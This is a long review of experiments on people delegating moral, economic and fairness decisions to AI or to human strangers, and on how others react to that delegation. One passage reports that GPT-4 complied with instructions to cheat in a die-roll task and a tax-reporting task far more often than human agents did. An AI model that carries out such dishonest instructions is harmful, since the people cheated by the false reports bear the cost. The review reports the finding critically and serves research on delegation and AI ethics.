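A related finding makes the self-serving account more believable. The dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI make a decision and could then read an explanation of it. Most wanted the explanation. People motivated to defend their existing view wanted it less, particularly when they would have decided differently from the AI. These participants only observed the decision and had not delegated it, but their behaviour is a problem for human oversight, which works only if overseers are willing to look at inconvenient information.

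### AI or a random stranger

In the first experiment, Hüholt and Szech asked people to explain their choice in their own words. Among those who delegated to AI, the most common reason was that it would make a better decision, which 44 per cent gave. Only 4 per cent of those who delegated to a human gave the same reason. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common reason for delegating to a human (44 per cent) than to AI (19 per cent).

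In one group, 68 of 400 participants delegated the choice to AI, and in the other, 27 of 400 delegated it to a human stranger. Thirteen of the 68 and 12 of the 27 mentioned responsibility, so the wish to hand it over was about equally common in the two groups. Thirty people expected a better decision from AI, while only one expected it from the stranger. Most of AI's additional support therefore came from people who said they had confidence in it.

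Hüholt and Szech read these answers as rationalisations. They note that in the second experiment people mentioned responsibility more often when the donation was hypothetical, perhaps because it was less embarrassing to admit. They may be right, but their account predicts that people with this motive will often hide it, so stated reasons do little to test the account.

Participants had a simple reason to prefer AI to the stranger. They knew only that the stranger had signed up for the same experiment, and few people would expect a random participant to choose better than they could. Hüholt and Szech reply that expertise means little in a dilemma with no right answer. However, participants who explained their donation often relied on factual claims, such as how deadly malaria is, how long a net lasts and how reliably families use it. People could reasonably think that AI knows more about these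 things than a stranger does. A fairer test of whether people prefer machines would offer an experienced charity analyst as the human delegate.

Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people much like the stranger and had no special insight. Participants did not know this, so their confidence rested on a general impression of AI. This supports the claim that ambiguity made AI more appealing, whether or not people were deceiving themselves.

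Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, also found that people would rather delegate to AI than to a human, but they attribute this more to people's reluctance to rely on each other. They start from research showing that people delegate too little to other people. Delegating to another person means giving up control and taking what researchers call a social risk, the risk of depending on someone who may let you down. In three studies, the preference for AI was strongest for decisions involving losses. Telling people how the delegate would reach a decision made them more willing to delegate to a human but not to AI, as one would expect if uncertainty about the other person had put them off.

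This account fits the most awkward result in the donation experiments, that people delegated less to humans when the choice became real. It fits the voucher results less well, since framing the decision as a loss did not increase AI's lead there. This may be because the losses fell on distant children and not on the participants. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) also supports the account. Lenders in that study were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human agent, even though borrowers then repaid less.

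There is good evidence that decision-makers who are going to delegate would rather use AI than an unknown person, but it is much less clear that they do so to escape responsibility. The results are also compatible with the earlier evidence of algorithm aversion in moral matters, though Hüholt and Szech present them as a contrast. Bigman and Gray asked observers to judge decisions by a doctor or a computer, and someone can think a doctor should decide about surgery while trusting AI more than a stranger to allocate a donation. Hüholt and Szech attribute the contrast to people's role in the decision, but all their participants were decision-makers, and they did not ask anyone to imagine being a parent whose child might get the net or the vitamins.

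### When delegating benefits the decision-maker

The donation experiments gave participants no reason to behave badly. Shifting responsibility is more troubling when the person who delegates also gains from the outcome, as Bartling and Fischbacher's players did.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), used a dictator game, in which participants divided $10 with a recipient who had to accept the result. Participants could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that involving the AI made selfishness feel easier. People who generally care more about others, and who would normally give more, were especially likely to involve it, as were people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility for the transfer.

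Under the definition used here, participants kept the decision about how to divide the money and delegated its execution to ChatGPT, which gave the recipient a code needed for payment. Tontrup and Sprigman designed the task so that ChatGPT had no real influence on the amount. This makes the result more striking in one respect, because participants could not justify using the AI on the grounds that it would judge better. But they chose whether to involve it, and some may have done so because they had already decided to give little. Generous people made more use of it, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since a generous person can still be looking for an excuse on a particular day.

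Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied dishonesty in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In their main task, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), participants saw the result of a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

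| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest, a partly honest or a dishonest player | About half |
| Set the machine's priority on a seven-point scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit | 12–16% |

The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is the clearest sign that using a machine can itself lower people's standards. Participants who wrote the rules had to specify every lie in advance, so they could not claim not to know what the machine would do. The much larger fall among participants who gave the machine a goal probably has more to do with vagueness. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares giving a goal to asking someone to minimise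 a tax bill and then looking the other way. A manager could likewise ask AI for the cheapest redundancy list without mentioning sick leave.

The scale may exaggerate the drop. Six of its seven positions gave at least some weight to profit, so someone who picked a middle setting as a compromise was asking for some dishonesty, perhaps without thinking of it as lying. Between a third and a half of those who cheated in this group cheated as much as possible, and the rest cheated less.

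The main experiment shows how people behave when they have to use a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether they want to use one. In a second experiment participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*. When participants wrote instructions for either a language model or a person, Köbis and colleagues found only some evidence that they intended more dishonesty with the model. Much of the effect may come from acting through an intermediary of any kind, as in Bartling and Fischbacher's game.

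The intermediaries' responses differed more clearly. Asked to cheat as much as possible on the die roll, GPT-4 complied in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for human agents, who could earn a bonus for following the instructions as intended. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The best safeguard at the time was an instruction specifically forbidding cheating in the task, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add. A human subordinate may refuse a dishonest order, so an unscrupulous decision-maker has a reason to prefer AI apart from its judgement or any effect on guilt.

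Inês Terrucha and Köbis are running a set of experiments, planned for 3,200 participants, in which people again control how an AI agent acts for them. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports that in the first results, people made more generous choices in the dictator game when they delegated than when they played themselves, the opposite of what Tontrup and Sprigman found. Participants here shaped the agent's behaviour, while in Tontrup and Sprigman's study ChatGPT only carried out a transfer. Someone setting a general policy may think harder about what is fair than someone handing over a particular sum. In three other games, where the outcome depended on both players' choices, delegation reduced cooperation. Across all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more money.

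## Games in which AI may act for the other player

In the donation experiments, the children who might receive a net or vitamins could not respond to a donor who left the choice to AI, but the other person in a negotiation or joint project can offer less or refuse to cooperate. Economists study such interactions with two-player games, in which each player's earnings depend on what both players do.

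Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) used five such games in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, and published a revised version as *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025). Each of their 2,905 players, from an online panel in the UK, faced every situation twice. In one case ChatGPT might act for them, and in the other it might act for their partner. The experiment therefore observed the same people as decision-makers and as people affected by someone else's use of AI. (Another 647 people, who bring the total to 3,552, tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.)

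### The five games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 points, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In the trust game, the first player can send 2 points, which the researchers triple, and the second player decides how many of the 6 to return. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets, and they earn more if they pick the same one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The stag hunt offers the same choice, but cooperating earns more than defecting if the other player cooperates too. The researchers picked one interaction at random to determine each pair's real pay.

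The prisoner's dilemma had these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| You defect | 8 | 3 |

Suppose you think your partner will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating earns you 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, on average. Defecting earns 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*, which is at least 2 points more. Someone who cared only about money would defect against both humans and AI, so people who cooperate must care about their partner or feel some obligation to them.

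In the stag hunt, by contrast, cooperating earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if not, while defecting earns 5 if the partner cooperates and 4 if not. Cooperating earns more on average whenever *p*, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above one half, so even a selfish player will cooperate with a partner they expect to do the same.

### Reactions to a partner's AI

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
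|---|---|---|
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Points offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. ChatGPT was acting for another participant, who would receive the money, so players who offered it less were being less generous to a person.

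ChatGPT always cooperated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, though players did not know this. The 30 per cent who defected against it in the stag hunt also hurt themselves, since they stood to earn 5 points instead of 8. In the questionnaire at the end, players rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person. Experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. In some versions people could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, but partners treated the personalised version no better.

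Social norms may be part of the explanation. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to judge how socially appropriate different ways of splitting money were, and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer. Offers seemed less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, and rejecting an offer seemed more appropriate when a machine had made it. But participants considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a human. They seem to object more to AI dividing the money than to AI rejecting an offer on its user's behalf.

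Dvorak and colleagues also compared cases in which the partner had chosen to delegate with cases in which ChatGPT took over at random. They combined players' choices into an index, with higher scores for choices that tend to raise earnings. When ChatGPT took over at random, players scored 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.69 towards a human. When the partner could choose whether to delegate, they scored 0.63 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards a partner who had decided personally. The gap doubled, and half of the increase came from players treating partners better when they chose not to delegate, which suggests that people may appreciate a partner's personal attention as much as they resent its absence.

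It is less clear that these reactions made people worse off overall. The 2024 version estimated that average earnings would fall by 6 per cent if both players behaved as people do towards ChatGPT, with losses from 3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 per cent in the ultimatum game. That estimate left out ChatGPT's own decisions. The published version included them and found that average earnings rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, because ChatGPT cooperated and made generous offers. Earnings fell in the coordination game, where it rarely picked the popular planet. The new title sensibly no longer mentions welfare. These results depend on a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a less generous model would produce smaller gains or none.

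### Open and hidden delegation

Players delegated 38 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know about it and 41 per cent when their partner would not (42 per cent in the 2024 version). They delegated least in the stag hunt and most when deciding whether to send money in the trust game, where more than half let ChatGPT choose.

Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people delegated less when they had to do so openly because they expected a worse reception. If so, the worry deterred very few of them. The overall delegation rates may overstate how much people wanted ChatGPT's judgement. Players had to write a short justification for each decision they made themselves, so some may have delegated to save effort. Others may have delegated to avoid responsibility for a selfish choice.

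When delegation was hidden, partners had to make a single decision without knowing whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. They behaved much as they would towards a human, with an index score of 0.71. People can therefore expect less trust and smaller offers if they reveal that AI is acting for them than if they keep it hidden. Dvorak and colleagues warn that disclosure requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, could cause unintended harms unless people come to trust AI more.

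The design may exaggerate this conflict between disclosure and cooperation. In the open version, players made two choices, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. A fairer test would tell some players that they faced a human and the others that they faced ChatGPT.

Disclosure also lets players protect themselves, a benefit that average earnings do not measure. In the trust game, ChatGPT tended to return little of the money it received, so players had good reason to be wary of sending it any. The fact that people cooperate more when they don't know who is deciding is therefore a weak argument for hiding it from them.

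Players could not easily have told whether AI was acting for the other player. The 647 raters generally did no better than guessing when they saw a human decision next to one of ChatGPT's. They did better when they could also read the justifications, because ChatGPT's were more technical. Where people exchange only offers and decisions, a duty to disclose the use of AI would depend heavily on their honesty.

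### If people came to expect hidden AI

Hidden delegation might do more damage once people learn how common it is. Players in the experiment already suspected that others would delegate, rating this belief at 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and they cooperated anyway. But they never learned what their partners had done, so they had no reason to feel deceived or change how they played.

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) came closer to testing this in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, an experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Participants played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token earned 0.4 coins for every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 coins and produced 1.6 for the group. In a second game, the group's reward depended on the lowest effort any member put in.

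The main comparison was between two sets of participants who could not use AI themselves. One set knew that nobody in their group could use it, and the other knew that some members might consult it. Knowing that others might consult AI lowered average contributions from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens (22 per cent) and, in the second game, average effort from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of 20 (18 per cent). Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

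These results suggest that hidden AI use would not stay harmless, but they are far from conclusive. Each condition had only about 80 people, and both differences were barely statistically significant. The AI only gave advice and did not decide for anyone. Participants were also under a ban that might not apply to others, so they may have resented the unequal rule or feared that better-advised players would take advantage of them. In ordinary life, most people who suspect others of using AI can use it too. Atella-Suri and Kube ran a condition like that but report it only in an appendix.

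The suspicion may also have been reasonable. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the first game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54. Whether a person is right to expect an AI-assisted partner to be selfish could therefore depend on which model the partner uses.

More experience of dealing with AI might reduce suspicion, but the evidence is mixed. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied three-player bargaining among 2,234 people in the US. In each of ten rounds, groups had 12 points to share, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some appeared on the others' screens as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18 per cent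 less than those presented as human, mostly because they got smaller shares of the deals they were part of. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. It was also nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human (15 pence a round) or as independent (16 pence).

Humans made every decision in that experiment, so the AI's behaviour cannot explain the gap. Behaviour did matter in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, in which participants exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds before choosing whether to cooperate. People who knew they were dealing with AI cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or that always cooperated. ChatGPT's unfailing cooperation in the earlier games might not have made partners more cooperative even if they had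 known about it. The messages may have helped the fair agents, whereas Godazgar and colleagues' players could communicate only by proposing splits.

### Punishing people who use AI

People in these games could treat a partner's AI less generously, but in most of the games they could not punish the partner for using it. Feier and colleagues allowed punishment in the experiment that led to their finding that machines protect people from it. The experiment took place at a German university in 2019. Each of the 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a third participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate. The person whose bonus was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4, depending on who had solved the puzzle and whether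 the answer was right.

Even after a wrong answer, people gave an average of €0.85 to decision-makers who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. When the delegate was a person, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83. Only the first difference is statistically significant, but this does not establish that an algorithm protects decision-makers better than a person does. The two differences are only about 35 cents apart, and the reported figures imply that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

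Participants did not clearly exploit any such protection. They delegated to the algorithm in 56 per cent of cases and to a human in 46 per cent, but the difference was not significant. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which was probably in the recipient's interest.

The 2021 version of the paper opens with the case of Lufthansa, which blamed its automated booking system when its fares rose after a rival airline went bankrupt in 2017. According to Feier and colleagues, the explanation did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies "can't hide behind algorithms".

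People were much harsher in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), by Niszczota and Grützner. One group of participants, the workers, counted emojis in five pictures, earning 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer. A representative UK sample of 491 people then saw how often each worker had used the button, and could spend part of their own 40 pence to destroy some or all of the worker's £1 bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus.

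On average, they destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model, and 36 per cent for workers who had used it for all five pictures. The amount rose steadily with use, though people who regularly used language models increased their penalties less. When workers reported their own use, those who said they had used no AI lost slightly more (11.5 per cent) than workers who could be seen not to have used it (9.7 per cent). People seem to have doubted these workers' claims, so widespread hidden use could also hurt those who don't use AI.

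Punishment in this experiment was cheap, since participants paid just over 7 pence to destroy 36 pence. They had no other way to respond. They were also outside observers, unaffected by the workers' use of AI. Most importantly, the workers had delegated a chore rather than a decision about someone else.

This last difference may explain why the two experiments had opposite results. The emoji counters collected a reward for work they had not done. In the puzzle experiment, the bonus went to someone else, and the person judging the decision-maker would benefit if the algorithm got the answer right. People may object to AI use mainly when it seems to let someone get paid for nothing. If so, a manager who uses AI to avoid an unpleasant task might face more resentment than one who uses the same system to make a better decision.

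### Delegating again when it pays

In experiments by Terrucha and Köbis, people were more likely to delegate to AI again when doing so had benefited them. Participants sometimes decided for themselves, sometimes had to delegate and sometimes could choose. They played the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave a shared job to the other, but both lose if nobody does it. Terrucha presented the results at a conference in June 2026, but RC Trust's account of them does not give the size of the effect.

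If people outside the laboratory learn in the same way, the penalty for delegating openly could encourage secrecy. People who disclose their use of AI would get worse offers, earn less and tend to stop delegating, while those who hide it would not have that reason to stop. This is an inference from separate experiments, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure would be hard to sustain.

People can delegate for profit without harming others. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon studied a game in which a group risks losing money if its members do not contribute enough. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, they report that groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated to artificial agents, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial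 intelligence* (2026), a review, attributes such results to commitment, because people who have handed over their decisions cannot change course in response to what others do. Yet participants in the game wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than humans. As in the stag hunt, people who underestimate AI in this way may cooperate less themselves and lose money as a result.

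## Dividing earnings between two strangers

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) let the people affected by a decision choose who would make it, whereas players in the economic games had no say in whether a partner used AI. Two strangers each earned some money, and each then chose whether a human or an algorithm should divide the total between them.

### Voting for a human or an algorithm

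The experiment ran online with 212 people from the University of Hamburg's participant pool, almost all of them students. Twenty served as human decision-makers, and the other 192 earned tokens in three tasks based on luck, effort and talent. In the luck task, they earned 100 tokens if a coin landed heads. In the effort task, they had 15 seconds to count the zeros in each of two grids of zeros and ones, and earned 100 tokens per grid. In the talent task, they earned 100 tokens for completing a visual pattern from an intelligence test. Participants knew that each kind of token would be worth between 1 and 6 cents, but not the exact value, so they had reason to care about all three.

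Each participant then saw their own tokens and those of a partner, and voted for a human or an algorithm to redistribute them. If the two disagreed, a random draw decided whose vote counted. Each participant did this six times with different partners. They saw the six results only afterwards, and rated how happy they were with each one and how fair it was on two seven-point scales. One of the six results determined their pay.

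The human was one of the 20 other participants, who received a flat €10 and an instruction to make a fair decision. To build the algorithm, Chugunova and Luhan first asked 506 people in the UK and Germany how they would divide tokens fairly between hypothetical pairs. The algorithm then chose a division at random, weighted by their answers. For example, when one person had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, it had a 76 per cent chance of leaving the tokens alone and a 22 per cent chance of splitting them equally, matching the shares of those surveyed who chose each option. Participants learned only that the algorithm would apply the decision patterns of several hundred people who knew about the tasks.

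Chugunova and Luhan also created a possible source of bias by having everyone first choose between a painting by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky. Earlier psychological research had found that even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. For 114 participants, both members of the pair and the human decision-maker knew which painting the others had chosen, so someone who chose Klee might expect better treatment from a decision-maker who had also chosen Klee. The other 78 participants heard no more about the paintings.

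| What participants knew | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about others' paintings | 63.3% |
| The human might favour them | 63.4% |
| The human had no reason to favour either of them | 63.5% |
| The human might favour their partner | 64.6% |

Overall, participants chose the algorithm 63.3 per cent of the time when bias was impossible and 63.9 per cent when they knew about the paintings. The figures count six choices per person, but the majority is large enough to be convincing even counting each person once.

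### What counts as a fair split

Chugunova and Luhan used three tasks because people disagree about which earnings someone deserves to keep. Libertarians, in the sense used here, would let people keep everything they earned, and egalitarians would split it equally. Meritocrats would share only what came from luck. Choice egalitarians would also share what came from talent, since nobody chooses their talents, but would let people keep the rewards of effort.

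In an example from the instructions printed in Chugunova and Luhan's (2022) working paper, Player A has no tokens for luck, 100 for effort and 100 for talent, while Player B has 100 for luck, 200 for effort and none for talent. In most sessions, luck tokens turned out to be worth 5 cents each, and effort and talent tokens 4 cents each.

Under the libertarian rule, A keeps 200 tokens worth 100 × 4 + 100 × 4 = 800 cents, or €8, and B keeps 300 tokens worth €13. Under the egalitarian rule, each player gets 50 luck tokens, 150 effort tokens and 50 talent tokens, worth 50 × 5 + 150 × 4 + 50 × 4 = 1,050 cents, or €10.50.

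| Rule | Tokens shared equally | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | None | €8.00 | €13.00 |
| Choice egalitarian | Luck and talent | €8.50 | €12.50 |
| Meritocratic | Luck | €10.50 | €10.50 |
| Egalitarian | All | €10.50 | €10.50 |
| None of these | Effort and talent | €8.00 | €13.00 |

In the last row, both players receive exactly what they would under the libertarian rule, but the way each type of earnings is divided is much harder to defend. A gives up half the tokens earned by talent, and B gives up some of those earned by effort but keeps the whole prize for winning a coin toss. Anyone who thinks people should keep what they earn would object to A and B giving up those tokens, and anyone who thinks good luck should be shared would object to B keeping the whole prize.

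When a decision followed none of the four principles, participants' ratings were 0.78 points lower for happiness and 1.38 points lower for fairness. Losing tokens overall had a smaller effect, lowering the ratings by 0.52 and 0.90 points. But participants did not rate a decision as less fair merely because they would have divided the tokens differently. One commented that an equal split was fair but that they would also have understood if the better player had received more. Another had gained from a mixed decision and still thought it unfair to their partner.

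If a decision follows a principle, the person who loses can recognise the reason for it, even if they disagree with it. Otherwise, the result looks arbitrary. About 13 per cent of the algorithm's decisions fitted no principle, compared with 3 per cent of the humans', because the algorithm made a separate draw for each kind of token. Each draw reflected what many people thought fair, but the combination could be one that hardly anyone would defend. Participants disliked these decisions equally whoever made them, so there was no sign that they forgave a human's mistakes more easily, as people had in the original work on algorithm aversion.

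### Is impartiality the attraction?

Most people chose the algorithm whether or not a human could be biased, although Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to prefer it only when bias was possible. Participants did notice the threat of bias, since revealing the paintings lowered their ratings of the eventual decisions by about a third of a point. But liking the same painting is a weak reason to expect favouritism, especially from someone who gains nothing by it, and the human decision-makers did not favour people who shared their taste. The experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

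The experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, by Marius Claudy, Karl Aquino and Maja Graso, involved much more obvious bias. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would decide whether to hire them and one where an AI program would. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, with an average rating of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Even so, 76.7 per cent chose the human. Of those who chose the AI, 93 per cent gave its lack of bias as a reason.

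In the second experiment, 369 people imagined facing decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. They chose between an AI that ignored characteristics such as race, gender and class, and a human who openly preferred people with certain characteristics. Some participants learned that they had the preferred characteristics, others that they did not, and the rest did not know.

| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
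|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| In an unknown direction | 37% | 63% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |

Many participants seem to have valued impartiality mainly as protection against bias that would hurt them, and gave it up when the bias favoured them. If participants had valued it for its own sake, most would have chosen the AI in all three cases. But more than a third turned down a human who would have favoured them, so self-interest cannot fully explain the choices.

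How sure people are of the bias also seems to matter. In the job interview experiment described earlier, participants who thought others in their profession looked down on them still mostly chose a human interviewer. They had reason to expect prejudice, but nobody had told them that this manager was prejudiced or that the AI was not.

Other researchers have found that a sense of unfair disadvantage makes AI more appealing. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* reports this for medical decisions set in the Covid-19 pandemic. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with 961 people, who favoured algorithmic decisions more when they attributed inequality to external causes. Together with Claudy and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that impartiality attracts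 people who expect a human to treat them badly. It does not explain why most of the Hamburg students chose the algorithm when they had no reason to expect bias.

### Why the majorities differ

Nearly two thirds of choices in Hamburg were for the algorithm, while more than three quarters of the participants who imagined applying for a job chose the human. One possible reason is that only the Hamburg students had real money at stake. Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' answers had no consequences. But hypothetical choices do not always favour humans. In Claudy and colleagues' second experiment, most people chose the AI when they did not know which way the human was biased. The students' stakes were also low, as they earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes, much less than most people would have at stake in a job application.

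The difference in the human alternative is a more promising explanation. The applicants could choose a skilled professional who would use personal judgement and whom they might hope to impress. One wrote that a machine would not take their charm into account. On average, the applicants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. The students' alternative was an anonymous participant who had no relevant expertise and would see only a table of tokens, much like the stranger in the donation experiments.

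The descriptions of the AI differed too. The applicants read that a program would use "large amounts of data" to predict their suitability, with no explanation of where the data came from. The students read that the algorithm would apply the views of several hundred people who had considered the same tasks, so they could reasonably have seen their choice as one between a single person's opinion and the opinions of many.

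Chugunova and Luhan doubt that students chose the algorithm to avoid relying on a single person, because attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. That is weak evidence, since someone who enjoys a gamble may still not want their pay to depend on one stranger's whim. A better test would offer a panel of several hundred people as the alternative to the algorithm. If most participants still chose the algorithm, their choice would show a preference for machines and not just for collective judgement.

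The kind of decision may also matter. Dividing tokens requires a view about fairness but no knowledge of the people involved, whereas an employer has to judge how well someone will do the job. Even the students were more likely to choose the human when they had earned more than their partner through effort or talent. They may have hoped that a person would appreciate what they had done, much as the applicants hoped to make a good impression. This is only a guess, because the number of fairness principles under which they stood to lose tokens did not predict their choices.

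### Choosing beforehand and accepting afterwards

Although most students voted for the algorithm, they were slightly happier with human decisions. On a seven-point scale, the same person rated a human's decision about 0.25 points higher for happiness and 0.24 points higher for fairness than an algorithm's, after accounting for the tokens they had gained or lost. These differences are small, and the one for happiness is about half the effect of losing tokens. They are also not very robust. When Chugunova and Luhan added 134 people who had no choice of decision-maker, the differences fell to 0.17 points for happiness and 0.12 for fairness, and the latter was no longer statistically significant.

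They suggest that a more consistent algorithm would probably close the gap. Their estimates make this doubtful, because the quarter-point gap remains after accounting for whether a decision followed a principle. The algorithm was inconsistent 10 percentage points more often, which would add only about 0.08 points to the average gap in happiness and 0.14 to the gap in fairness.

People could vote for the algorithm and still prefer a human's decision without contradicting themselves, because they voted on a procedure without knowing its result and then rated a particular result. People who got the decision-maker they had voted for were no happier than people who did not, and having a vote made no difference to the ratings either. Since all six votes came before any of the results, the experiment cannot show whether people regretted their choice or would have switched to a human.

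The preference for human decisions also seems to depend on the result. Participants who had not lost tokens were 0.37 points happier when a human had decided, but those who had lost tokens were no happier with a human decision. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it fits a broader pattern of people reacting more mildly to machines. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates, because they are less likely to think it has a prejudiced motive. People also give a company less credit when its algorithm reduces gender inequality than when its employees do. Similarly, students may feel that their work has been recognised when a human gives them tokens, and may take it more personally when a human decision makes them lose tokens.

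More recent experiments on reactions to AI decisions differ too much from Chugunova and Luhan's to count as replications. Damiano Paoli's comes closest in subject. As planned in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025), a human or ChatGPT-4.1 redistributed money between pairs of workers, and 300 US adults reviewed the results. They could pay a small fee to find out whether the original inequality came from luck or merit, and then change the split. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) reports that reviewers were no more likely to overrule AI than a human. But the reviewers were outside observers, and the workers whose money was at stake had no say in who decided. In August 2026, Paoli registered a second study in which reviewers know the source of the inequality from the start.

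Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, show how much people's ratings of managers depend on the outcome. In their experiment, 556 US adults solved a puzzle in teams of three, and a human or AI manager supposedly gave the best player a £0.50 bonus. In fact, there was no manager and the winner was chosen at random. Before the task, participants generally rated human managers more favourably than AI ones. Afterwards, winners rated their managers as more trustworthy, competent and fair, while losers rated them less favourably and were especially critical of AI managers presented as female. A good rating given afterwards may therefore reflect little more than the fact that the participant won.

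People can also accept a worse result from AI without having chosen it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 Minecraft players to make a tool in three ten-minute rounds. A manager rated each attempt as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that followed rules based on the worker's progress paid 18. Workers considered the two about equally fair and were about as motivated under either. A second AI, trained on other people's ratings of recorded games, paid only 11 cents, and workers considered it less fair and were less motivated.

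Dong and colleagues attribute workers' tolerance of the first AI's pay to a weaker emotional reaction. Workers' sense of fairness did depend less on whether that AI had rated them above or below their own assessment, but the researchers inferred the emotion from this pattern. Part of the pay gap also arose because the AI rated people above their own assessment less often than human managers did. Workers who missed out on this extra pay had little reason to feel cheated, and they did not know what human managers were paying others for the same work.

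## Hiring: managers, workers and job applicants

Managers and employees answered different questions about layoffs, so their preferences are hard to compare. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* by giving both sides of a hiring decision a choice between a human and an algorithm, with real money at stake. Their online experiment had 744 people in the role of workers and 754 in the role of managers, all from the United States.

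### The same decision from both sides

Workers spent two minutes on each of three tasks: completing visual patterns, counting zeros in grids, and a job task that mixed the two. Each worker chose whether a manager or an algorithm would later hire one worker from a pair. The manager or algorithm would have each worker's gender and scores on the first two tasks, but not on the job task. The hired worker received an extra 50 pence.

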